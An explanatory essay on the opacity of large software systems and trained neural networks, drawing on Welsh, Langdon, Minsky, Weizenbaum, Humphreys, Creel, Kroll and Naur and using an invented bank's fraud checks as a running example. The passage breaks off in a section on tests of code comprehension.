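# Who understands large software systems and neural networks?

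## Programs, trained networks and the claim that nobody understands them

A large software system is a program, or a group of programs that work together, that many people write and change over years or decades. Examples include operating systems, web browsers and the systems that manage a bank's accounts. To make a neural network, people instead write a fairly short training program, which produces a long list of numbers that the network uses to compute its outputs. Computer scientists have said that nobody understands large software systems, and have said the same about neural networks.

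The claim that nobody understands programs or trained networks concerns people who will never look inside either. *Programming for All* (2021), a position paper on computing education, starts from the observation that people make programs, but that most users did not write the programs they depend on and so have to decide whether to trust them.

### Source code

Programmers write source code as text in a programming language, which is somewhere between English and algebra. A processor cannot run this text, so another program, usually a compiler, translates it into a list of machine instructions. Each instruction is a very small step, such as fetching a number from memory, comparing two numbers, or jumping to a different place in the list if the first number was larger. The translation generally drops the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose, because the processor doesn't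 need them. People who want to know how a program works therefore ask for the source code.

Take an invented bank that wants to stop fraudulent payments. A programmer there writes two lines:

```
if amount > 9000 and payee_is_new:
    hold_for_review(payment)
```

The bank now holds any payment above 9,000 to someone the customer has never paid before, so that a member of staff can look at it. This is a hand-written heuristic, a rule of thumb that someone coded because it usually gives a good answer. It takes a reader a few seconds to see what it does. Somebody at the bank picked 9,000, presumably for a reason.

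Reading even a short program line by line is not always enough to understand it. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, Minsky (1967), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, prints eight lines of code that find the square root of a number X. The program starts with a guess of 1, replaces the guess R with the average of R and X/R, and repeats this until the square of the guess is within 0.001 of X. For X = 9, the guesses are 1, 5, 3.4, 3.02 and 3.0001. Minsky remarks that each line is perfectly clear, but that it takes mathematical analysis to show that the guesses approach the root and that the loop stops. In the online text of the essay, the program's last line mistakenly prints the leftover error instead of the root. The line is legal code and would run, so only a reader who knows what the program is for can tell that it is wrong.

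Large programs grow through changes made by many people. Suppose house buyers complain about delays, and a second programmer at the bank exempts payments to solicitors' accounts from all checks. Some years later, a third programmer adds a check that holds any payment made within a day of a change to the customer's phone number, and happens to place it after the exemption. A thief who has taken over a customer's phone number can now send the money to a crooked solicitor, because the new check never runs on that payment. Nobody chose to create this gap, which results from two changes that each look sensible alone.

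Real systems contain hundreds of thousands of such changes. The magazine Eurozine puts the Hubble space telescope at two million lines of code, the Firefox browser at about ten million, Facebook at over sixty million and Google at roughly two billion. Reading Google's code at one line per second, day and night, would take about 63 years.

### Weights and training

In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges writes that people know a network's training code, because they wrote it. They also know the arithmetic the network consists of and its objective, the task on which training measures success. They do not know, in any deep way, what the millions or billions of numbers that training produces amount to.

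The bank can show this on a small scale. Instead of writing a rule, it collects past payments, each with a label that says whether it turned out to be fraud, and describes every payment by three numbers: the amount in thousands (a), a 1 if the payee is new and otherwise a 0 (n), and how many payments the customer has made that day (k). A programmer settles the shape of the calculation and fills it with random numbers, the weights. The training program runs the past payments through, measures how far the results fall from the correct labels, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would make the error grow or shrink. It then moves every weight a little in the helpful direction:

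new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

This procedure is gradient descent. After many repetitions the error stops falling and the bank has a classifier. Opened, it might look like this (the numbers, like the bank, are invented):

```
0.41    2.07    0.16   -4.38
0.23   -1.15    0.52   -1.90
1.36    0.74   -0.91
```

The program computes one sum from the first row, 0.41a + 2.07n + 0.16k − 4.38, and another from the second row in the same way. It replaces any negative sum with zero. It then uses the third row to compute a score, which is 1.36 times the first sum, plus 0.74 times the second, minus 0.91. The bank holds the payment if the score is above zero.

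A customer's first payment of the day, 9,500 to a new payee, scores 1.46. The bank holds it, as it would have under the hand-written rule. A payment of 8,900 to a new payee scores 1.13, and the bank holds that one too, although the rule would have let it through. A little algebra shows that the network starts to hold payments to new payees at about 6,880 for a customer's first payment of the day and at about 4,530 for the fifth. Neither figure appears among the eleven weights, and nobody at the bank chose either.

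The algebra for eleven weights is short enough to do by hand, but large language models, which write text by predicting the next word or piece of a word, have billions of weights. Gyges explains that when such a model writes a poem, every word depends on the whole request, the words already written, a small random factor and the exact values of the weights, and no one can hold all of that in mind. Calling the result "just statistics" is correct but explains very little. Gyges also finds it odd that the makers of neural networks have to take apart their own products to learn how they work, since engineers usually do this because another firm made the product and kept its design secret.

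### Welsh and his critics

In January 2023 Matt Welsh, a computer scientist who then ran an AI start-up, published an essay called "The End of Programming" in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large computing society. He predicted that trained models would replace most hand-written software and wrote that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". His evidence was that researchers were still publishing papers on newly discovered behaviour in existing models.

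W. B. Langdon, a reader in London, objected that this was nothing new. In *The End Is Not Clear*, on the magazine's letters page for July 2023, Langdon and Welsh argued over whether it set AI models apart at all. According to Langdon, no person or team understands existing large computer systems, the largest of which exceed a billion lines of code. Staff leave, the team that wrote a system may no longer exist, and the people who now maintain it never knew all of it. The world still uses these systems every day and profits from them.

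Welsh granted the complexity but replied that people can still inspect source code and understand it, by hand or with automated tools, unless someone wrote it in a deliberately perverse language such as Malbolge. By contrast, he described a large model as "essentially just a bunch of floating point numbers" (decimals as a computer stores them) and compared looking for its workings to trying to untangle the brain by examining its connections under an electron microscope.

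Langdon's claim is about what people know about the systems they run, while Welsh's is about what they could find out if they looked, so both can be right. It may well be true both that nobody now at the bank knows that the solicitors' exemption comes before the phone-number check and that any competent programmer could discover it in an afternoon. But being able to understand any given page of a program is very different from being able to understand the whole, and Welsh's reply doesn't address that difference. He was less hopeful in his slides for a talk that May, *Large language models and the end of programming* (Welsh, 2023). There he conceded much of Langdon's case by saying that computer science had always meant humans writing, maintaining and understanding programs, and that humans "suck at all of these things".

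Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming and also has a post in philosophy there, objected to Welsh's half of the comparison on different grounds. She asked what it would mean to understand a large model. *Bigger than a Blackbox* uses the example of a network that recognises dogs. People find it puzzling that the network's internal parts do not seem to match a wet nose, ears or fur, but Hill sees no reason why they should. People may themselves recognise dogs by the gait or the tilt of the head without being able to say so, and the features that people find obvious vary with time and place. Western societies once sorted personalities by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, for example, and nobody would expect to find those four inside a network. Hill calls deep learning a "number-crunching white box" whose every step is open to view, and argues that it seems mysterious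 because people try to force the results into familiar concepts.

The bank's classifier partly supports her view. All eleven weights can be read, but neither of the two intermediate sums has to represent an idea that the fraud team would recognise. Hill also calls the search for meaningful parts misguided, which is a prediction about what researchers will find. Gyges describes a finding that counts against this prediction, because it shows that at least some human concepts do appear inside networks. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of their models that appeared when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced the pattern to a high level, the model brought up the bridge whether or not it made sense to.

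### Minsky and Weizenbaum

Langdon could have cited writers from more than fifty years earlier. In a 1967 essay, Minsky set out to refute the belief that a computer can do only what someone has first worked out with complete precision. One of his examples is a program for the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Warren Teitelman, then at MIT, had built a system that let him correct such a program by typing in "advice", for instance to reject any move that would get missionaries eaten. He could do this without knowing much about how the program measured its progress. But Minsky saw that some other change might keep the program from ever using the advice, and then "someone might get eaten anyway". The programmer could either study the whole program and repair it properly or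 add another piece of advice.

Minsky wrote that programmers who keep choosing the second course lose track of the details and begin "to hope instead of know". He expected worse once several people could work on one program from different terminals, each adding advice and testing it on different examples, because none of them would understand the whole program. His answer to the saying that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do was that "There isn't any one programmer." He wasn't greatly troubled by this, and saw it as an unavoidable drawback of programs that could do more than their authors could spell out.

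Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, drew a much darker conclusion from the same facts in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He had in mind the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games. Teams had built them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. He argued that organisations then make decisions by rules that no one knows explicitly, and that these rules become immune to change, because anyone who alters a system without understanding it in detail is likely to break it. The second claim has not held up as a general law, since programmers still change operating systems and banking systems that none of them fully understands, though they do risk breaking them.

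Weizenbaum blamed the lack of an underlying theory as well as size. He contrasted the military systems with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. Programming errors aside, a user who doubts one of Mathlab's results must be disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory, which the user can examine. A patchwork of techniques that programmers strung together until it worked has no such theory behind it. Weizenbaum also quoted a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people might understand how a machine performs its task only long after it has finished, when criticism no longer helps.

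Weizenbaum repeated the argument in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which has a whole chapter on "incomprehensible programs", according to Eurozine. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, notes that the book quotes Minsky's passage about the missing programmer. The complaint was common by then. Most of the computer scientists Rosenberg talked to had a favorite example of an incomprehensible system ready, and many smiled knowingly as they named it. The example was often a large operating system.

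Another passage from the 1976 book, reprinted by Weizenbaum's granddaughter Natalie on her website, bears on Hill's question. Weizenbaum wrote that we always understand something at a certain level, and that in practical affairs there is no ultimate understanding. An actuary uses mathematical tools whose foundations he has probably never studied, and people count out change without knowing the axioms of arithmetic. By that standard, the bank's fraud team understands its two-line rule if it can say which payments the rule will stop, even though nobody on the team could follow the machine instructions the compiler produces from it.

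## What it means for a system to be opaque

The bank's fraud team knows enough about its two-line rule to do its work, but a programmer moving the rule to a new computer needs to know other things, such as how the old machine stored the amounts. A definition of opacity therefore has to say who is trying to understand the system and what they need to know.

### Humphreys's definition

The usual starting point is a definition from the study of computer simulations, which scientists use to calculate how something like a climate or a galaxy will develop. The philosopher Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to an agent X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

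On this definition, opacity is relative to a person, so one program can be opaque to a customer and clear to the programmer who wrote it. It is also relative to a time. The gap in the bank's phone-number check may be opaque to a new programmer on Monday and clear to her on Tuesday, after a day's reading. An element is epistemically relevant if it bears on whether X has good reason to accept the result. Which elements are relevant varies, and Humphreys gives the example of a proof in which one mathematician needs to see a step that another finds too trivial to include. The word "all" makes the definition very strict, because ignorance of one relevant element is enough to make a process opaque. Humphreys leaves it to his readers to define partial opacity. Essential opacity covers only what X could never do, such as check a trillion operations by hand, and not what X hasn't done yet.

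In these terms, Langdon called large programs opaque to the people who now run them, and Welsh replied that only trained models are essentially opaque.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, interpret Humphreys's "impossible" as impossible for human beings with limited time, space and mental capacity, because a person checking a trillion steps involves no logical contradiction. They also distinguish between a person who lacks access to the steps, for instance because the computer discards them as it goes, and one who has every step on paper but can't check them all. What counts as one step also depends on the person. An engineer who already knows how a processor's circuits add two digits can treat an addition as one step, so a program that only prints "hello world" need not be opaque to her.

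In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2019), Creel objects that Humphreys puts too much weight on speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but a programmer can read the code and the logs afterwards. The harder problem is that there is too much to check, and someone can know every element of a process and still lack the understanding they wanted. Humphreys himself quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no obvious way to find the turbulence or the temperature.

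Rosenberg had already argued in 1980 that incomprehensibility depends on the context and on the criteria people apply, so it isn't a property of the system alone. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. She was most interested in cases where people lose sight of how a system relates to the problem they think it solves, which reading the code doesn't fix. For example, anyone can read the bank's rule and still not know whether holding payments above 9,000 catches thieves.

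A workable definition of opacity must include both a person and a purpose. A system is opaque to a person, for a given purpose, when that person cannot know the facts about how it works that matter for that purpose.

### Causes and kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, sorted opacity by cause. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists the causes as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. An owner can end secrecy by publishing, and a person who lacks the skill can learn it or hire someone who has it. Neither remedy works for scale and complexity. In machine learning, Burrell traced this kind of opacity to a mismatch between the mathematics and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". As with the bank's classifier, training does not require the weights to match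 ideas that a person would use.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that even skilled people run out of time. An engineer may be able to follow any part of a model but lack the time to get through all its weights, and the developer may replace the model before she finishes. They call this opacity in practice and distinguish it from opacity in principle, where no human is in a position to understand the system. But they apply the second term too broadly when they include systems whose mathematics nobody knows yet. Someone may work out the mathematics later, so not knowing it makes a system opaque now but not, in Humphreys's terms, essentially opaque.

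Creel leaves secrecy and lack of skill aside and considers only skilled people who have access to the system. She distinguishes three things that they may or may not know about it:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the abstract rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models tend to lose it as programmers add kludges, which are local patches that make the model work but have no basis in the science.
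- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model through two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and the comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope that hangs from a balloon, and no amount of reading the code will reveal that this has happened.

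Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others. For instance, programmers often know which algorithm a package implements without knowing how its code implements it.

### A secret rule, an open program and a published network

The bank's two-line rule, if kept secret from customers, can be compared with an open-source program of ten million lines, about the size of Firefox, and with a large neural network whose developer has published the weights. The questions about the algorithm, the code and the run assume a skilled reader with access. For the secret rule, that reader would be one of the bank's programmers.

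| | Secret two-line rule | Open-source program, ten million lines | Large network, published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque through secrecy? | Yes, to customers | No | Not the weights, but often the training data |
| Opaque through lack of skill? | Hardly | Yes, to most users | Yes, to most users |
| Opaque through scale or character? | No | Through scale, as a whole | Through both |
| Does a skilled reader know the algorithm? | Yes | In most parts, less so where patches have piled up | The training procedure, but not what the network learned |
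| Does a skilled reader know how the code carries it out? | Yes | In any part she studies, but not throughout | She can follow the arithmetic, but not what each weight contributes |
| Can a skilled reader find out what happened in one run? | Yes, if the bank keeps logs | Usually, with effort | Yes, down to every intermediate number |

Secrecy gives the bank limited protection because the rule is so simple. A customer could find a limit below £20,000 to the nearest pound by making about fifteen test payments to people she had never paid before, halving the range of possible limits each time.

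Anyone can read the code of the open-source browser, but reading all ten million lines at one line per second would take 116 days without sleep, and the reader would have forgotten most of it by the end. Yet the program may not be opaque to someone who only wants to fix one fault in how it prints a page.

The published network is the most peculiar of the three because a researcher can record everything that happens in one run and still not know the algorithm. Most programmers know less than that about the runs of their own software. Creel explains that anyone with the weights and an input picture could trace the response of each artificial neuron and predict how the network will classify the picture, but would still not know why the network classifies pictures correctly or how much each neuron contributes. Humphreys later called this representational opacity, according to Ratti's *Epistemic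 Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026). What the network has learned is implicit in its weights and spread across many of them.

Having a network's weights without its training data leaves another gap in understanding, though researchers can sometimes infer what the data contained. Creel describes how Google researchers used a network to generate pictures of what it classed as dumbbells. The pictures showed arms attached to the dumbbells, presumably because the training photographs so often showed someone lifting one.

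### Counting the paths through a program

If scale alone could make software opaque, most of the software in use would be opaque to everybody. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, come close to arguing this. Their measure is the number of paths through a program, meaning the different sequences of instructions that the computer might carry out. The bank's rule has two paths, since a payment either meets the condition or does not. A second two-way branch after it makes four paths, a third makes eight, and each further branch doubles the number again. Symons and Horner estimate that real software has about one such branch in every ten lines, so a program of only 1,000 lines has about 100 branches:

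paths = 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30

At one test per second, they calculate, testing every path would take about 10^13 times the lifetime of the universe. Faster machines hardly help. At a million tests per second:

1.3 × 10^30 paths ÷ 10^6 per second ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^16 years

That is still about three million times the age of the universe. Testing a million times faster would allow only 20 more branches, or 200 more lines of code. Symons and Horner estimate that the largest program anyone could test completely, at one test per second for five to ten years, is about 300 lines long. But they round 2^30 to 10^8, when it is closer to 10^9, and the correct figure is about 280 lines.

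They also deny that sampling can replace complete testing. They argue that a scientist can estimate a thermometer's error from about a hundred readings, but nothing guarantees that software errors follow the regular patterns that statistical methods require. This goes too far, because the bank can pick 1,000 payments at random from last month's traffic and check what the program did with each. If the program handled all of them correctly, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that it gets fewer than about three in a thousand such payments wrong, however many paths it has. The estimate does not extend to payments unlike last month's, which may well include a thief's.

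A stronger reply is that testers need not check every path. Imagine a program that examines a form with 100 boxes and prints a reminder for each box left empty. It has 2^100 paths, but if what happens at one box never affects another, a tester needs to try each box only once full and once empty, which makes 200 cases. A guide to structured testing from NIST, the American standards institute, uses a similar method. Testers choose a small basis set of paths that combine mathematically to give all the others, and for 100 two-way branches in a row the set has 101 members. Symons and Horner know of this smaller count and point out that it measures something different from the number of ways the program could run.

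Testing each branch separately is enough only if the branches are independent, and at the bank they weren't. The solicitors' exemption and the phone-number check would each have worked if tested alone, and only a payment that involved both would have exposed the gap. One hundred branches form 4,950 pairs with four combinations each, so testing every pair takes at most 19,800 cases. A computer that runs a million tests per second would finish in a fiftieth of a second, though somebody would still have to decide the right answer for each case. A program is therefore opaque because its parts affect one another in ways that nobody has noted, not because of its size alone. This is one reason why programmers divide large programs into modules.

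Path counting also gives an odd result for trained networks. A network a million times the size of the bank's classifier would still carry out the same multiplications and additions in the same order for every payment. If the processor replaces negative sums with zero in a single instruction, the program can compute a score without branching. Its path complexity would then be close to 1, the figure that Symons and Horner give for Newton's theory of motion. The parts of a network affect one another through sums, which a count of branches doesn't measure.

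### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that no system is beyond understanding. People build a system for a purpose and decide that it is fit for that purpose before they use it. They must have had grounds for that decision, and outsiders can ask what the requirements were, who set them, which alternatives the designers rejected and how they tested the result. Kroll calls what outsiders learn from these questions intensional understanding, after the logician's term for defining a collection by a rule instead of a list. Outsiders can also gain extensional understanding by studying the system's inputs, outputs and effects. He thinks operators who plead that nobody can understand their system are using their power over other people to avoid accounting for a choice.

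His best example is COMPAS, a program that helps American courts judge whether an arrested person is likely to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Other researchers then showed that this disparity follows mathematically when arrest rates differ by race, as they did in the area, and a given score must mean the same risk for everyone, as the designers required. So they explained an important feature of the system from its design goals and results, without tracing how it calculated any particular score.

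The bank's eleven-weight classifier partly supports Kroll. Nobody could work out from its design goal, which was to match the labels on past payments, that it would start to hold payments to new payees at about £6,880, since other sets of weights might have met the goal as well. But the bank can find this out from inputs and outputs. Whole-pound amounts up to £100,000, with a new or known payee and up to twenty payments that day, make four million cases, and a computer can list all the results in seconds. The bank would then know exactly what the classifier does with any payment in that range, even if nobody could explain why the weights came out as they did.

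Nobody can list every request that a large language model might receive. If the model uses 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^94 possible requests of twenty tokens, far more than the paths in Symons and Horner's program. Auditors can therefore test only a sample, which can show whether the model treats two groups differently on ordinary requests but can't rule out strange behaviour on a rare one.

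Kroll concedes much of this. He accepts that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, and that an audit is not guaranteed to reveal how a system works. This seems to conflict with his claim that mechanisms "can always be examined and explained". His argument does show that no system is opaque for every purpose, which matters to a court that wants to know whom a program harms, but it gives little help to an engineer who needs to know what a network will do in an untested situation.

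### Trust in a process that nobody can check

Durán and Formanek accept that most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, but deny that scientists must therefore distrust the results. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is likely to be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists may likewise believe a simulation's results if that kind of simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

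Durán and Formanek say that evidence of reliability can come from four sources: tests of the program against its mathematics and against observation, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. They consider the tests stronger evidence than expert judgement, which can be idiosyncratic. Unlike Goldman, they also require scientists to have reasons to think that the tests themselves are reliable. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

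A system's good record is evidence only about the conditions in which people have used it. Symons and Horner (2019) observe in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* that even long use exercises only a tiny fraction of a program's paths. For many purposes this does no harm. As they point out in an earlier paper, nobody needs to test how an airbag controller behaves at over 300 miles per hour. The danger is that conditions change without users noticing. Ratti describes how a network might sort medical images into cancerous and healthy by relying on non-medical information left in the images by mistake. Its record would be excellent until a hospital supplied images without that information.

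Popularity is weak evidence too, since CLASS and CAMB were both standard packages when the comparison exposed their errors. That case suggests that agreement between models is better evidence than a history of use, but only if the models are independent in the respects that matter. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy that were built on different principles and supported each other's results. Both started from the same initial conditions, so comparing them could not have revealed a mistake in those conditions.

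Doboszewski and Elder apply this kind of test to the imaging of black holes, where astronomers collect data faster than they can analyse it and want to use trained networks to help. They conclude that astronomers can trust an opaque network without being able to explain it, as long as other methods independently check its results. They are more worried about simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because the builders of these simulations do not fully understand why they succeed or fail. A network trained on the simulations could reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong about the black hole.

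## What it means to understand a program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own knowledge of how the program deals with some part of the world. He called this knowledge a theory, and thought that someone who had read every line of a program might still lack it. He regarded source code, manuals and design documents as secondary to the theory.

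### The compiler and the factory monitor

Naur drew on two cases that he had seen himself or heard about from people with first-hand knowledge. In one, a group of programmers, A, had written a compiler that worked very well. A second group, B, had to write a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's work. Under a contract, group A supplied the annotated source code, a great deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

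Group B planned how to add the new parts of the language and sent its plans to group A for review. In several major cases, group B proposed patches instead of using facilities that group A had built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in the documentation. In Naur's words, the patches "effectively destroyed" the structure's "power and simplicity". Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. With this help, group B finished its compiler.

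Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without guidance from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that many unrelated additions had made that structure useless.

The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. Its producer adapted each copy to the customer's sensors and displays. The programmers who installed the system and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Other programmers, who ran particular installations, had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly had difficulties because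 they had not understood the documentation well enough. The first group easily resolved these difficulties.

### Ryle's notion of a theory

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that to have a theory is to be prepared to state it or to use it. The theory need not be scientific. In one of Ryle's examples, a housewife measures a floor and a carpet, and can then both tell her husband which way round the carpet will fit and lay it. Similarly, people who have mastered Euclid's theorems can recite them, solve new problems with them, answer objections and work out the dimensions of a field.

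Naur applied this to programmers. He argued that someone who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond anything in the documents:

- They can relate the program to the world, by saying what each part of the code is for and where the program handles any given part of the activity it supports.
- They can justify each part of the program, by explaining why it is as it is.
- They can change the program well, because they see how a new demand resembles what the program already does.

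According to Naur, a programmer can usually make a change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour, but only someone who has the theory of the program can tell which ways fit it and which are patches. The difference matters when the next programmer has to build on the result. At the invented bank, a programmer with the theory of the payment checks would have known not to put the phone-number check below the solicitors' exemption.

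Naur also argued that nobody could reduce a theory to rules. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics must recognise that it applies to pendulums, planets and similar things, and Naur thought people could not state the criteria for such similarities, just as they could not for faces, tunes or the taste of wine. He added Ryle's argument that intelligence cannot consist of following rules, because people can follow a rule intelligently or stupidly, so they would need further rules for how to follow the first ones, and so on without end.

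### The death and revival of programs

On this view, a program is alive as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, but its death shows when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this standard, the military systems that worried Weizenbaum may have been dead before anyone used them, since most of their programmers had already left. A program can presumably also die gradually while its team stays, if the team's understanding falls behind what the work requires. Some programmers now call this gap cognitive debt.

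Naur wrote that new programmers can keep a program alive only by working closely with people who already have its theory, much as a music student needs a teacher. He called it "strictly impossible" to revive a program's theory from its documentation alone, but added that this would rarely be necessary, because a new team would almost always start with some knowledge of the original theory. Even with that knowledge, he expected revival to be slow and frustrating, and to produce a theory that differed from the original and might not match the code. He recommended that the new team discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more and might cost less.

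### Whether a theory can survive on paper

Naur's argument about likenesses shows at most that rules can't replace judgement. A reader might still acquire that judgement by studying documents and practising. Thousands of students who never met Newton learned his mechanics, which is Naur's own example, and Ryle mentions books among the things that enabled them to grasp it. Ryle also held that someone with a theory can explain it in writing, including the reasons for preferring it to its rivals, and he was suspicious of any thinker who boasted of a good argument that he could not publish. So Ryle supports Naur's distinction between having a theory and merely being able to recite it, but not Naur's claim that programmers can't express their theories.

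Naur could reply, correctly, that students of mechanics must solve many problems, usually with a teacher's help, before they have the theory. But a programmer can also practise on an inherited program by repairing small faults and watching what happens.

His two cases are weaker evidence than he thought. The blogger codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, points out that group B had the information it needed but did not know which parts mattered. A short guide to extending the compiler, with worked examples, might have solved much of the problem. In the monitoring case, the programmers who struggled had personal guidance as well as documents, so the fault-finders' years of daily practice may explain the difference better than their contact with the designers does. The cases show that having good documentation is not enough, but they don't show that patient study of it must fail.

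Open-source projects provide evidence on a much larger scale, because their main programmers often leave and the public record of changes shows what happens next. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers publish and develop code. It identified each project's core developers, roughly the smallest group who were the main authors of at least half of the files. In 315 projects, all of the core developers had stopped contributing for at least a year. New core developers, usually just one person, took over 128 of these projects, or 41 per cent. In 41 per cent of those 128 projects, none of the new core developers had made any changes before the old ones left.

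Less popular projects do worse. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects and found that about 90 per cent had lost all their core developers at least once. Only 27 per cent of those ever attracted a new core developer.

These figures measure activity, not understanding. A project counted as rescued once somebody new had done a large enough share of the work, even if their patches were as bad as group B's. The failures don't prove Naur right either, since perhaps nobody tried to rescue many of the abandoned projects. A survey by Avelino and colleagues gives him some support, because it suggests that many rescuers still had someone to ask. Of the 29 new core developers who said what had helped them, 12 mentioned friendly and active owners or members, while only two mentioned clean, well-designed code.

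Programmers can also preserve some of what they know in tests, which are small programs that run other code and compare the result with the expected one. A test of the bank's rule might check that the program holds a payment of 9,001 to a new payee and lets one of 9,000 through. Anyone who accidentally breaks the rule will find out when they run the test. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, argues that code is the first medium in which people can both store knowledge and check it by running it. AI programs that write code rely on this, because what they learn while working goes into the code and not into their weights. If they can continue the work later, at least some of the theory must survive outside anyone's head.

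But Monperrus accepts that a computer cannot execute the reasons behind a choice, so programmers have to put them in comments, which no test can check. The test at the bank would protect the figure of 9,000 for decades, but nobody could learn from it why the figure was not 8,000.

Naur can still answer that a team that revives a program builds a new theory rather than recovering the old one. This answer makes his claim safer but less important, because a bank that needs to change its payment checks can manage with a new theory, as long as its programmers can use it to explain the code and change it well. His more modest claim, that revival is expensive and the new theory may not fit the old code, is much more convincing. The original programmers' reasons are the part of the old theory that a new team is least likely to recover, and without them the team may have to guess which hand-written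 rules still serve a purpose.

### How experienced developers understand large systems

Levy and Feitelson, in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, asked experienced developers what it means to understand a whole system. Omer Levy, a software architect with 20 years' experience, interviewed 11 people for about an hour each. Nine worked at three companies, one was a start-up developer well known for open-source work, and one was a professor who had founded several firms. The interviewees had 4 to 28 years of experience. The researchers analysed the transcripts separately and then compared notes. They later sent professionals 32 statements based on the results and received 56 responses, eight of them from interviewees.

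The sample was small and far from random. All the interviewees came from one country, ten were men, and the researchers distributed the survey through people they knew. The study is therefore better evidence of what developers mean by understanding than of how common any opinion is.

Nearly all the interviewees distinguished at least two levels of comprehension. Black-box comprehension is knowing what a component does, including what goes in and what comes out, while white-box comprehension is knowing how it does it. At the bank, a programmer who writes `hold_for_review(payment)` only needs to know that this command stops the payment until a staff member has looked at it. Someone investigating why some held payments never reach the staff must know how the command works inside.

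The interviewees wanted to understand no more than they had to. They often used outside components without reading them and judged them by their popularity or their author's reputation. They said this works until they have to read a component's code because something inside it affects the rest of the system, for example when the component runs too slowly or changes data that another part relies on.

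Levy and Feitelson added two less familiar levels. Out-of-the-box comprehension covers how code interacts with what lies beneath and around it, such as the computer's memory layout, and developers rarely need it except to make a program faster. Unboxable comprehension is knowledge of the assumptions and considerations behind the code, which nobody can reconstruct from the code. One interviewee described parts of a system that nobody knew well any more, where people could still fix bugs but no one understood the philosophy of the module. This is close to what Naur meant by the death of a program, though a program does not seem completely dead if people can still fix its bugs.

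Understanding a system also meant more than understanding a lot of code. The interviewees talked about the main parts, how data moves between them, and the purpose of the whole. One recalled a tracking system that performed badly because another part of the system did not adjust the exposure well enough when the light changed. Improving the tracking code would not have solved the problem.

The interviewees' views on documentation partly support Naur's view. They agreed that some assumptions can't be seen in the code, but several distrusted documents that nobody had kept up to date. One developer's approach to comments was to "respect them and suspect them". Another preferred to learn from the tests that a project runs before accepting any change, because programmers have to keep those tests current for the project to keep accepting changes.

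The interviewees most often estimated that about 20 per cent of a team's members understand its system well, although they thought the share could exceed half in teams of up to four. They based these estimates on impressions rather than measurements. Levy and Feitelson say one of their main insights is that nobody can fully understand a large system, but they warn that their insights may not hold universally.

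### Four tests of understanding

If understanding were a single ability, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* lists the tasks that researchers have set. As *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) shows, they most often asked people to answer questions about a piece of code (33 times), work out its output (26) or summarise it (22). But Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, reports that the few studies that compare common measures overwhelmingly find no correlation between them. Researchers have also rarely defined what they were trying to measure. It is safer, then, to ask separately about four things that a person might be able to do:

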